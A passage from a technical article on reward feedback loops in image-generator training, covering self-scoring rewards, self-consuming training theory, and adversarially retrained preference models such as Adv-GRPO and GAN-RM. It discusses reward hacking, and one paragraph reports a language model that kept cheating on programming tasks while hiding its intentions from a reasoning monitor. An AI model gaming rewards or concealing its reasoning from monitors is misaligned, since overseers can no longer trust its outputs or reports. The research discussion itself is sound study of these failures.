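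| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Text rendering | File size, GenEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.687 | 0.626 | 334 KiB |
| Self-confidence, public model | 0.692 | 0.626 | – |
| Self-confidence, new run | 0.474 | 0.446 | 213 KiB |
| CANDOR | 0.706 | 0.704 | 374 KiB |

Lee and colleagues had predicted the loss of detail from the original generator's behaviour. They generated 16 pictures for each prompt and compared them within each group, as GRPO does. The generator's self-confidence correlated at about −0.75 with a picture's complexity. When two pictures for the same prompt differed in correctness, self-confidence ranked the better one higher only about half the time. The generator's confidence without any prompt ranked the pictures almost identically (a correlation of 0.999), so the score carried practically no information about whether a picture matched its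 prompt.

Their own reward, CANDOR, subtracts that common part. It compares the denoising error without the prompt to the error with it:

$$D = \log \text{MSE}(\varnothing) - \log \text{MSE}(c)$$

A flat background makes both errors small and largely cancels out. A high $D$ means the prompt helped the generator denoise the picture. The better of two pictures had the higher $D$ in 60% of pairs on GenEval and 63% on text rendering, a weak but real signal. Training on $D$ for 2,000 iterations produced no collapse, although the same changing weights generated and scored the pictures. But GenEval slipped from 0.715 at iteration 1,040 to 0.706 at the end, and text rendering from 0.722 at iteration 1,520 to 0.704. Lee and colleagues tested only this generator.

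They also ran a version of the fixed-panel check, which is rare in this literature. The generator could have raised $D$ just by getting worse at denoising without a prompt. To rule this out, they used the trained generator to rescore a fixed set of the original generator's pictures. The average log error without the prompt fell from −0.9834 to −0.9869, so worse denoising did not contribute to the rise in $D$. The error with the prompt stayed at about −1.0036, so the average reward for these pictures, which is the difference between the two errors, fell from about 0.020 to 0.017. The scorer therefore drifted by about a sixth, without visible harm. GRPO responds to the ranking of pictures within a prompt, and the average does not show whether that ranking changed.

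Generators that build pictures piece by piece show a similar pattern. *IRIS* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2025) measured certainty as how far Janus-Pro's predictions for each piece were from a uniform guess. Rewarding high certainty made the pictures plain and uniform, and four outside scores dropped quickly. Rewarding low certainty raised the one-billion-parameter model's overall WISE score from 0.28 to 0.38, but the seven-billion-parameter model barely improved (0.469 to 0.471). The low-certainty reward can also be exploited, because random noise maximises it. When the researchers followed its gradient directly, the pictures became meaningless within a few hundred steps. GRPO avoided this, probably because it can only choose among pictures that the generator already produces.

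Feedback may not have caused these collapses. Self-confidence already favoured simple pictures before any training, so a frozen copy of the scorer could have pushed the generator the same way. That would be ordinary reward hacking. Only Kim and Cho's comparison between a frozen and a moving scorer distinguishes the two explanations here. It favours the moving scorer, but the margins look small compared with the disagreement over whether their method works at all.

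### What repeated selection does to a generator

A separate line of theory studies generators that train on their own selected outputs, which researchers call self-consuming training. The image service Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, for instance, and the user enlarges one. The dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures, and a later generator may learn from them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this process with a preference that never changes. In each round the generator produces $K$ pictures, a user picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, and the next generator learns to reproduce the picks. If $K$ is large, the distribution of pictures changes as

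$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}$$

Each round multiplies a picture's probability by $e^{r(x)}$, apart from normalisation, so after $t$ rounds $p_t(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. This is the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty of strength $1/t$. Ten rounds therefore amplify the 0.2-point bonus for vivid colour as much as training with a penalty strength of 0.1 would, and 100 rounds as much as 0.01 would.

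Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The variance then shrinks to zero, and eventually only pictures with the highest reward available at the start remain. This requires no reward model drift, and nobody has to compute a reward or label the rejected pictures.

Mixing in reference data changes the outcome. If a fraction $1-\eta$ of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference set, the update becomes

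$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

where $H_t$ is the factor by which selection raises or lowers a picture's share. The first term sets a floor. With half reference data, no kind of picture can fall below half of its share in the reference set. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that, if the process starts from the reference distribution, the average of $e^{r}$ stays above its starting level, so some of the benefit of selection remains.

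Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, published in October 2026, let the preference change as well. They describe each picture by a list of features $\varphi(x)$ of length one, and the users' taste by a vector $w_t$ of length at most one. The reward is the match between the two, $r_t(x) = \langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$, and users pick a picture with a probability proportional to $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$, where $\tau$ sets how choosy they are. The generator follows the update above. The taste then moves a little towards the generator's average output:

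$$w_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\Big((1-\alpha)\,w_t + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{t+1}}[\varphi(x)]\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speed of adaptation, and the projection keeps the vector's length at or below one. (Wei and colleagues write $\beta$ for this speed.)

Without reference data, every single picture $x_i$ is a possible end state, in which the generator produces nothing else and the users want nothing else. The lock-in theorem gives conditions under which the process must end there. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the initial share of all the other pictures. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the initial taste is close enough to $\varphi(x_i)$, then

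$$1-p_t(x_i) \le \left(\frac{\lambda}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{t}\big(1-p_0(x_i)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is less than $1-\varepsilon$ and limits how much of its ground a rival can keep in one round. The share of everything else therefore shrinks geometrically to zero.

These conditions are strict. If the pictures have no features in common, $x_i$ must start with more than 87.5% of the output. The theorem therefore shows that a picture that already makes up nearly all of the output will come to make up all of it, but not that any small lead will grow that far.

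Wei and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, the generator made 10,000 pictures, a formula standing in for the users selected 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on the selection. When the simulated users initially preferred only aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats dominated instead. The change in preference over time contributed little to this apparent lock-in. At their adaptation speed of 0.01, the initial preference still had 82% of the weight after 20 rounds, so a fixed preference for aeroplanes would have led to much the same result. Wei and colleagues also found that changing the speed did not alter the lock-in.

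Their model describes people whose tastes shift because of what they see, so applying it to a reward model is only an analogy. The analogy fits best when a developer retrains the reward model with the generator's selected outputs as good examples, because its scores then also shift in favour of what the generator produces. It fails when the outputs serve as negatives, because the scores then shift against them. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) is closer in subject. According to Wei and colleagues, it analyses how a model in training can corrupt a learned estimate of a fixed human preference.

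### A loop with two styles

A small example shows how the starting point can decide the result when the preference does move. Suppose that a generator produces only two styles, A and B, which people like equally. Retraining makes the reward model favour whichever style is more common, in proportion to its lead. If $p$ is the share of style A, each round multiplies the odds of A by $e^{g}$:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\,e^{g_t}, \qquad g_t = 0.4\,(p_t-0.5)$$

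The bonus is zero at an even split and never exceeds 0.2 points, yet generators that start at 55% and 45% end up at opposite extremes.

| Round | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A, starting at 55% | 55% | 63% | 78% | 94% | 99% |
| Share of A, starting at 45% | 45% | 37% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

A developer who saw only the final generator might conclude that people prefer style A, even though a chance difference of a few points at the start would fully explain the result.

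Now suppose that a share $m$ of each round's data comes from a reference set with equal numbers of A and B. Near an even split, each round the loop multiplies A's lead by 1.1 and the reference data multiply it by $1-m$. The lead disappears if $1.1\,(1-m) < 1$, or $m$ is above 1/11 (about 9%), and both starting points then return to 50%. With 10% reference data, just above the threshold, the lead takes about 70 rounds to halve. With 20%, it takes between five and six. Below the threshold, the reference data still prevent total collapse, but the outcome depends on the starting point. With 5%, the two generators settle at about 84% and 16%.

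The threshold depends on how strongly the reward model responds to the lead. If the coefficient were 4 instead of 0.4, the reference share would have to exceed 50%. The loop also amplifies any imbalance in the reference set. In the original example, with 20% reference data split 60:40 in favour of A, the generator settles at about 66% A.

### How much reference data is enough?

Wei and colleagues prove a general result of the same kind. With enough reference data, the generator and the taste converge to a single end state from any starting point. The condition they prove to be sufficient is

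$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}\big(2+e^{2\tau}\big), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

where $\eta$ is the share of generated data. The constants grow very quickly with $\tau$, the choosiness of the users.

| Choosiness $\tau$ | Close to 0 | 1 | 5 (used in the experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference share required | 83% | 99.7% | all but about one picture in 10 billion |

At the setting used in the experiments, a training set of 5,000 pictures could not include any generated ones. Far less reference data was enough in the experiments themselves. With 90% reference data, the ten classes stayed close to equal whether the initial preference was for aeroplanes or cats. With 80%, the four tracked classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) each made up between 9.7% and 11.3% of the output after 20 rounds. With 50%, each made up between 5.9% and 7.7%, which is below an equal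 share of 10% but above the guaranteed minimum of 5%.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and it gives developers no practical figure to aim for. Their other experiment, which gave the classes at risk more weight in the reference set, is more useful to developers. With only 33% reference data, the four classes then kept between 8.4% and 11.3% each. A well-chosen reference set can therefore replace a larger one, provided that the developer knows in advance what is likely to disappear. This was known in the experiment, which used ten labelled classes, but a gradual shift towards saturated colour would be harder to anticipate.

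### A critic that overfits its early samples

Retraining on the generator's outputs can cause trouble even when the labels come from elsewhere. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. Its method, TDPO-R, adds a critic, a small network that takes a still-noisy image and predicts the score a fixed reward model will give the finished one. The critic learns from the generator's samples throughout training, and its predictions help set the reward at each denoising step.

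Zhang and colleagues suspected that the critic would suffer from primacy bias, the tendency of networks in reinforcement learning to overfit the first data they see, which here would be pictures the generator no longer makes. To test this, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic score, reset parts of the critic every ten epochs, and checked the pictures with ImageReward and other outside scores. Resetting the active neurons, those that respond to the current inputs, reduced over-optimisation more effectively than a KL penalty. Resetting the dormant neurons made over-optimisation worse.

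Zhang and colleagues' charts clearly show that the resets helped, but the reason is less certain. If early overfitting were the whole problem, resetting every neuron should also have helped, but it made matters worse. They suggest that dormant neurons limit over-optimisation and that a full reset removes this limit. Resetting the active neurons also raised the proportion of dormant ones, so the critic may have improved because it had less capacity to overfit to anything, early or late.

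TDPO-R is also only a partial case of the loop. The generator's changing outputs determine which pictures the critic learns from, but the fixed reward model supplies the targets. The critic can become outdated or too specialised, but unlike the self-labelling reward model, it is not trained on its own mistaken judgements.

### When both sides adapt

There is therefore little direct evidence about the full loop in image generators. The studies of self-scoring involve no preference model, the selection in Wei and colleagues' experiments follows a formula, and TDPO-R's critic copies a fixed reward. None retrains a preference model on its own labels and tracks a defect from round to round.

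Most of the relevant experience comes from language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists three causes of reward hacking: the loss of information when a single score stands for many human aims, the pressure of optimisation, and mutual adaptation between a model and its evaluator. The survey also describes updating the evaluator as one remedy, because it keeps the scores relevant as the model's outputs change. However, Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that if the model and evaluator adapt to each other without outside information, they can settle on shared errors instead of removing them. This could look like success, since training would be stable and the scores high.

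Wang and colleagues support the warning with two findings about language models. First, reward signals generated entirely by the model itself often failed to produce a reliable internal judge, and human preference data remained necessary. Second, developers used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they made the monitor part of the training signal, the model kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning. An image generator can similarly learn to produce only the defects that its reward model misses, even though it has no written reasoning.

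The survey recommends two safeguards for developers who update the evaluator during training. They can keep adding human preferences from outside the loop, and they can make the evaluator and the model compete, so that the evaluator learns to give lower scores to whatever the model currently exploits.

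## How does adversarial retraining tie a preference model to reference images?

Adv-GRPO applies the second of these safeguards to images by training a generator and a preference model against each other. Mao and colleagues presented the method at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. They had noticed that existing reward models give low scores to many high-quality pictures. Their method retrains the reward model while the generator trains, using such pictures as positives and the generator's current outputs as negatives.

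### One training cycle

Mao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 as the generator in their experiments. They made eight reference images per prompt with Qwen-Image, another open generator. With PickScore as the reward model, one cycle runs as follows.

1. The generator makes 16 pictures for each prompt, in ten denoising steps.
2. PickScore scores the pictures, and GRPO turns the scores within each group of 16 into advantages.
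3. Training updates the generator on two denoising steps, picked at random from the noisier half of the process. The update changes only a small set of added weights, an economy known as LoRA.
4. The program compares the average score of the generated pictures, $\bar r_{\text{gen}}$, with that of the reference images, $\bar r_{\text{ref}}$.
5. If $\bar r_{\text{gen}} > \bar r_{\text{ref}}$, training also updates PickScore. Otherwise PickScore stays as it is.

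The updates to PickScore are small. They change only the last two layers of its vision network and leave the part that processes the prompt unchanged. The learning rate is $5\times10^{-6}$, one-sixtieth of the generator's $3\times10^{-4}$. Training lasted 1,000 iterations.

PickScore's updates minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ref}}\big[\log R_\phi(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{gen}}\big[\log\big(1-R_\phi(x)\big)\big]$$

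where $R_\phi(x)$ is the estimated probability that picture $x$ is a reference image. This is the discriminator's objective from generative adversarial networks with the sign reversed. A reference image adds 0.1 to the loss if its probability is 0.9, but 2.3 if it is 0.1.

PickScore does not produce such a probability. Its scores for these pictures are around 22, and only the differences between them are meaningful. Kirstain and colleagues also tried training it by comparing each picture with all the others in a batch, but that too gives only relative probabilities. Mao and colleagues do not explain how they convert the score into a probability.

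Passing the raw score through the sigmoid function would turn a score of 22 into a probability within a billionth of 1. The reference images would then have almost no influence on the update, which would just push down the scores of generated pictures. Subtracting a constant near 22 first would avoid this, as would using the difference in score between one reference image and one generated picture.

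### What full retraining would reward

Suppose that one kind of picture, such as an oversaturated sunset, makes up a share $p_{\text{ref}}$ of the reference images and a share $p_{\text{gen}}$ of the generator's outputs. If the reward model gives all these pictures the same probability $R$, they contribute

$$-p_{\text{ref}}\log R - p_{\text{gen}}\log(1-R)$$

to the loss. The derivative with respect to $R$ is zero when $p_{\text{ref}}/R = p_{\text{gen}}/(1-R)$, which gives

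$$R^* = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}+p_{\text{gen}}}$$

This is the formula for the best discriminator again, so a style that makes up 20% of the references and 60% of the outputs scores 0.25. All other images make up 80% of the references and 40% of the outputs, so they score 0.67. If the style made up 60% of the references and 20% of the outputs, it would score 0.75 and training would make it more common.

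The formula contains no term for human preference, so a fully retrained PickScore would predict only how closely a picture resembles the reference images. For example, if both sets contain the same share of blurred pictures, it would score sharp and blurred pictures alike, even if people strongly prefer the sharp ones.

The same result in log-odds form is

$$\log\frac{R^*}{1-R^*} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{gen}}}$$

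Retraining on pairs of one reference and one generated image would lead to the same values, apart from a constant. If the generator trained on these log-odds while the reward model stayed fully up to date, each small step would reduce the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$. The reward would then act like a KL penalty that pulls the generator towards the reference images instead of towards its starting version.

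### How small updates preserve some of the preference

Stopping retraining well short of the optimum can remove a small bias while keeping most of a strong preference. Suppose PickScore initially adds 0.2 points for vivid colour and 2 points for sharp focus. Vivid pictures make up 20% of the references and 60% of the outputs, while 90% of both sets are sharp. Full retraining would change the colour bonus to −1.79, the difference between vivid and other pictures in the log-odds of being a reference, and the sharpness bonus to zero. The table is based on the assumptions that each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance and that the shares stay the same.

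| Bonus (points) | Original | After 1 update | After 10 updates | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid colour | +0.20 | 0.00 | −1.10 | −1.79 |
| Sharp focus | +2.00 | +1.80 | +0.70 | 0.00 |

One update removes the bonus for vivid colour and a tenth of the preference for sharpness. After ten updates, the preference model has lost about two-thirds of its preference for sharpness and heavily penalises vivid colour. In real training, the generator would then make fewer vivid pictures, which would reduce the penalty, but nothing would restore the preference for sharpness.

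How much of the original preference survives therefore depends on the number of updates as well as their size. The trigger should limit the number, but Mao and colleagues do not report how often it fired. In the supplement, they write that the generated pictures scored higher than the references throughout training. If they mean the score that the trigger uses, the trigger's condition was always met, and only the small size of the updates protected the original preference. In that case, PickScore also underrated the references from the start, before the generator had learned to exploit anything.

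A direct check would be to test the retrained PickScore on held-out human choices. Mao and colleagues report no such test.

### What the trigger can miss

The trigger compares scores, which combine true quality $q$ with the reward model's error $e$. It fires when

$$(\bar q_{\text{gen}} - \bar q_{\text{ref}}) + (\bar e_{\text{gen}} - \bar e_{\text{ref}}) > 0$$

The trigger depends only on the sum, so it can fire when it shouldn't and fail to fire when it should. The table gives three made-up cases, with the generated images measured relative to the reference images.

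| True quality | Overestimation | Difference in score | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 | Retrains PickScore, as intended |
| −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 | Does nothing, although PickScore overrates the outputs |
| +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 | Retrains PickScore, although the outputs are better |

If a generator's pictures are worse than the references in other ways, it can gain 0.4 points from garish colour without any correction. Even if the generated and reference pictures had equal average scores, they might not be equally good. If the generator's pictures are better than the references, retraining labels them as negatives and penalises whatever makes them better. This is less likely while the references come from a much stronger generator, but the penalty limits how far a generator can improve beyond them.

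Retraining can also fail because the trigger compares outputs with references, whereas GRPO compares only the 16 pictures that the generator made for the same prompt. If every Stable Diffusion 3 picture has a faint texture that Qwen-Image pictures lack, retraining can penalise the texture and lower all 16 scores by the same amount. The generated pictures then score below the references and the trigger stops firing, but the advantages are unchanged because the differences between the 16 scores are the same as before. A vivid picture in the group still gets its 0.2-point bonus. Retraining can correct a defect only if some pictures in a group show it more than others.

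### A reward without a preference model

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of PickScore's bias remains after retraining. They therefore built a second version of Adv-GRPO that uses no human preferences at all. It relies on DINOv2, a vision network that learned from images without labels. DINOv2 turns a picture into one vector for the whole image and another for each small patch. Its weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small classifier $h$, called the head, which turns each vector into a score. The reward is

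$$R_\phi(x) = 0.7\,h(f_{\text{image}}) + 0.3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S} h(f_j)$$

where $S$ is a random selection of $n$ patches. The whole-image score mainly reflects content and structure, while the patch scores reflect texture and fine detail.

The head learns with a hinge loss, which for the whole image is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\max(0,\,1-h)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}\big[\max(0,\,1+h)\big]$$

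The loss on patches has the same form. A reference image stops contributing to the loss once it scores above 1, and a generated image once it scores below −1, so training concentrates on images the head has not yet clearly separated.

The hinge loss also has a different optimum. If the head could assign any score to each kind of picture, the loss would be lowest with +1 for kinds more common among the references and −1 for kinds more common among the outputs. A style that made up 20% of the references would get −1 whether it made up 60% of the outputs or 21%. A small head on frozen features cannot separate pictures that sharply, so its scores should be more graded.

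Training updates the head ten times for every update of the generator, without waiting for a trigger. Resemblance to the references is the whole reward, so there is no original preference to protect. Mao and colleagues demonstrated this with two other reference sets, anime pictures and science-fiction scenes, each of which moved Stable Diffusion 3 towards its own style. With anime references, Adv-GRPO deliberately produces the kind of change that was an unwanted side effect of the reward in the earlier example of a generator that drifted towards anime.

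The DINO reward also ignores the prompt, so it cannot directly check whether a picture shows what the user requested. Training with it still raised GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69 and the accuracy of requested text from 0.59 to 0.69, possibly because malformed letters and missing or merged objects make a picture look less like the references, whatever the prompt. The reward would not penalize a well-drawn picture of the wrong animal for such flaws.

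Mao and colleagues tried SigLIP, another vision network, in place of DINOv2, using only its whole-image features. They show sample pictures that look better than the original generator's, but give no measurements.

### Rewards that follow a fixed rule

Some rewards have no weights to retrain. To measure the accuracy of requested text, an optical character recognition (OCR) program reads the text in a picture and a rule compares it with the prompt. Mao and colleagues combine this kind of reward with a measure of similarity to a reference image:

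$$R(x,c) = \lambda\,R_{\text{rule}}(x,c) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x,x_{\text{ref}})$$

CLIP is the image-and-text network on which PickScore is based, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts of the reward. Both parts stay fixed during training, so the results provide no evidence about adversarial retraining, although the paper presents them under the name Adv-GRPO. They show whether similarity to a reference image can restrain a narrow reward.

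### Scores and human judgements

On automatic measures, Adv-GRPO nearly matched Flow-GRPO, the standard method with a fixed reward. For each method, the two columns below come from separate training runs.

| | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO, PickScore and text rewards combined | 21.60 | 0.91 |
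| Fine-tuned on reference images | 21.60 | 0.68 |
| Adv-GRPO | 22.78 | 0.91 |
| Adv-GRPO, DINO reward | 21.90 | 0.69 |

Flow-GRPO's PickScore lead of 0.04 over Adv-GRPO makes the two practically equal, since it predicts that people would choose Flow-GRPO's picture about 51% of the time. In the human evaluation, however, experts preferred the image quality of Adv-GRPO in 70% of comparisons.

| Adv-GRPO version | Compared with | Aspect | Win rate |
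|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO, PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| DINO | Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO, PickScore | Image quality | 93.5% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO, similarity to references in DINO features | Image quality | 66.3% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO, similarity to references in DINO features | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
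| Text and CLIP similarity | Flow-GRPO, text | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Text and CLIP similarity | Stable Diffusion 3 | Match with prompt | 77.6% |

Two of these figures appear together in the abstract, 70.0% for image quality and 72.4% for aesthetics. They come from different versions of the method, compared against different opponents, so they do not show that a single generator improved on both measures.

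With PickScore as the reward, Adv-GRPO made image quality worse than it had been before training. Mao and colleagues state on their project page that the gain in aesthetics came with a loss of image quality, which covers distortions and other artifacts. Retraining PickScore reduced the damage that Flow-GRPO caused but did not undo it, possibly because the update reaches only the last two layers of the vision network. Those layers can reweight the features they receive, but if the earlier layers barely encode a duplicated limb, the last two cannot learn to penalise it.

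The DINO version did much better on image quality, winning 93.5% of comparisons against Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, compared with 70% for the PickScore version. It also beat the original Stable Diffusion 3 on all three aspects that the experts judged. But its PickScore was only 0.2 points higher than the original's, which predicts that people would choose its pictures over the original's 55% of the time. Either PickScore misses most of the improvement that the experts saw, or the experts used different standards from the users whose choices trained it, or both.

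The paper's main text and supplement describe the evaluation differently, so the precision of these win rates is uncertain. According to the main text, 12 experts compared pictures for 100 prompts in each reward setting, and ten pairings of methods produced 12,000 judgements. The supplement instead describes ten groups of comparisons with 100 questions in total, three experts per question and 300 judgements. Neither 72.4% nor 93.5% is possible with exactly 300 votes, so 12,000 fits the results better unless some votes are missing.

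With 100 prompts per pairing, the margin of error on a 70% win rate is about nine percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the 100 questions were divided among all ten pairings, each win rate would be based on about ten prompts. The margin would then be about 28 points, and a 70% win rate would not rule out an even split.

PickScore may also be a fairly easy test for any remedy. In its supplement, *GRPO-Guard* describes reward hacking under PickScore as minor compared with hacking in its other training tasks. Adv-GRPO's retraining has not been tested on a preference model that does more obvious damage, such as the HPS reward that made Janus-Pro's scores collapse.

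### Could something simpler have worked as well?

Mao and colleagues compare Adv-GRPO with a KL penalty, a combination of rewards, and ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is probably unfair to the KL penalty, which lowered Flow-GRPO's PickScore from 22.82 to 21.84 in their test. When Liu and colleagues used a well-chosen penalty on the closely related Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained for longer, the score fell by only 0.1 points. Mao and colleagues are right that the penalty is sensitive to its setting, but their figures seem to come from a setting that was too strong, a run that was too short, or both.

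The run with combined rewards is also weak evidence about combined rewards in general. It ended with a PickScore below that of the untrained generator, even though PickScore was part of its reward. The text reward had evidently dominated, and a different balance might have worked better. Adv-GRPO's figures of 22.78 and 0.91 come from two specialised generators, and raising each score in a separate generator is easier than raising both in one.

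Ordinary fine-tuning is the more useful comparison because it tests whether the reference images would have been enough by themselves. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 to reproduce them without a reward slightly lowered its PickScore. Experts preferred the DINO version of Adv-GRPO to this fine-tuned model in more than 70% of comparisons, for both aesthetics and image quality. How training uses the references therefore seems to matter. A likely reason is that fine-tuning trains the generator to reproduce every reference image, including those beyond its ability, while GRPO reinforces the best images it can already make.

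Another comparison keeps the same references and changes only the reward. Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity uses a fixed formula to reward each picture for being close to a reference image in DINOv2's feature space. Adv-GRPO with a trained head beat it on image quality and aesthetics. This is better evidence for learning the reward than any comparison involving text accuracy, but it does not show which part of the change helped. The trained head compares whole sets of pictures instead of rewarding closeness to particular ones, uses patches as well as whole images, and keeps learning as the generator changes.

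Adv-GRPO also appears to need few references, judging by DINO similarity, which is the average similarity between generated pictures and references in DINOv2's feature space.

| References | None (original generator) | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO similarity | 0.592 | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.621 |

Two hundred reference images did as well as the full set. But DINOv2 supplies the features for both the measure and the reward, so this is not an independent test of quality. A generator trained towards 200 pictures could also lose subjects or styles that those pictures lack and still score 0.621. Mao and colleagues varied only the number of references, but Wei and colleagues' experiment with ten labelled classes suggests that the choice of references matters too.

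### References made by another generator

Every reference image in the main experiments came from Qwen-Image, so Adv-GRPO tied Stable Diffusion 3 to another generator's images rather than to real photographs or new human judgements. This was practical because Qwen-Image can make eight pictures for any prompt, whereas some prompts describe things that no photograph shows, such as a spaniel with planets for eyes.

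Part of the improvement is therefore distillation, the transfer of abilities from a stronger model to a weaker one. The fine-tuning comparison suggests that the discriminator transfers these abilities better than direct imitation, but it doesn't show that adversarial retraining could improve a generator with no stronger model to learn from.

Generated references have one important advantage over self-labelled data as protection against degenerate feedback. Mao and colleagues made the references before training, so they do not change as Stable Diffusion 3 and the reward model adapt to each other. If the generator starts to produce a defect that the references lack, they still provide evidence against it.

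Reference images give the preference model no evidence against a defect that they also contain. If 60% of Qwen-Image's sunsets are oversaturated and 60% of the generator's are too, full retraining gives the generator's oversaturated sunsets a score of 0.5, the same as its other sunsets. A generator that starts at 20% is rewarded for making more oversaturated sunsets. The supplement lists richer colour saturation among the improvements from the DINO reward. Stable Diffusion 3's images may have been too dull before, or the model may have copied a bias from Qwen-Image. The experts' preference for the new pictures does not settle this, because people who compare two pictures may favour the more vivid one. Comparing the new pictures' colours with those of similar photographs would help, at least for prompts that describe ordinary scenes.

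The reference images also have to be better than what the generator already produces. In the project's code repository, Mao and colleagues list Qwen-Image as a generator they would like to train next. Its outputs would start with nearly the same distribution as the current references, so the discriminator would have almost nothing to learn. If training then changed the generator, even for the better, retraining the discriminator would pull the generator back towards its original outputs, much as a KL penalty does.

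## Must the discriminator keep learning, or is training it once enough?

Adv-GRPO's results do not show how much of its benefit comes from updating the reward during training. A developer could instead train a discriminator once, on reference images and the starting generator's outputs, and use it as a fixed reward model, which in an ideal case would be enough.

The best discriminator for a starting generator $\pi_0$ gives each picture the log-odds $\log(p_{\text{ref}}/\pi_0)$. If the generator trained on these log-odds with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and training ran to its exact optimum, the generator would produce

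$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, the starting distribution cancels out and the generator matches the references exactly. If oversaturated sunsets make up 60% of the starting generator's outputs and 20% of the references, they make up 20% of its outputs after training. Other values of $\beta$ do not give an exact match.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
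|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversaturated sunsets after training | 38% | 20% | 4% | 1 in 40 million |

With a weak penalty, the sunsets almost disappear, because the frozen discriminator keeps marking them down even after they have become rare. An updated discriminator would stop once their share fell to 20%, the same as in the references. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that, with no penalty at all, the best response to any fixed discriminator is to produce only the picture it rates most likely to be real. They describe each generator update in ordinary adversarial training as a partial collapse towards that picture.

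A real discriminator is also unreliable on pictures that resemble neither the references nor the starting outputs. Both probabilities are close to zero for these pictures, so the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. A generator that trains for long enough can find some that score highly.

### Refreshing the discriminator between rounds

GAN-RM, which Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fake it till You Make it*, keeps its discriminator fixed for one round at a time. The discriminator, a small classifier on top of CLIP's image network, learns to tell apart 500 target images from JourneyDB, a collection of enlarged Midjourney pictures, and 500 ordinary outputs from the generator. The generator then makes ten pictures for each prompt, and the discriminator picks the best and the worst. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on these pairs, making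 the winners more likely and the losers less likely. In the next round, the discriminator learns from the new generator's outputs and the same target images.

The table compares the results with Diffusion-DPO, which uses about a million human-labelled pairs. FID measures how far a set of pictures is from a reference set in a vision network's feature space, so lower is better.

| | FID | ImageReward | PickScore |
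|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.460 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.869 |
| GAN-RM with DPO | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.032 |
| SDXL | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.235 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.628 |
| GAN-RM with DPO | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.305 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training with 500 unlabelled images gave better results than training with a million labelled pairs, even on PickScore, which was trained on the same collection of human choices as Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, the labelled pairs gave clearly higher preference scores. FID favours GAN-RM because it was measured against JourneyDB, the source of GAN-RM's target images. In a human study with 14 volunteers and 50 prompts, the trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 won 74.4% of comparisons with the original.

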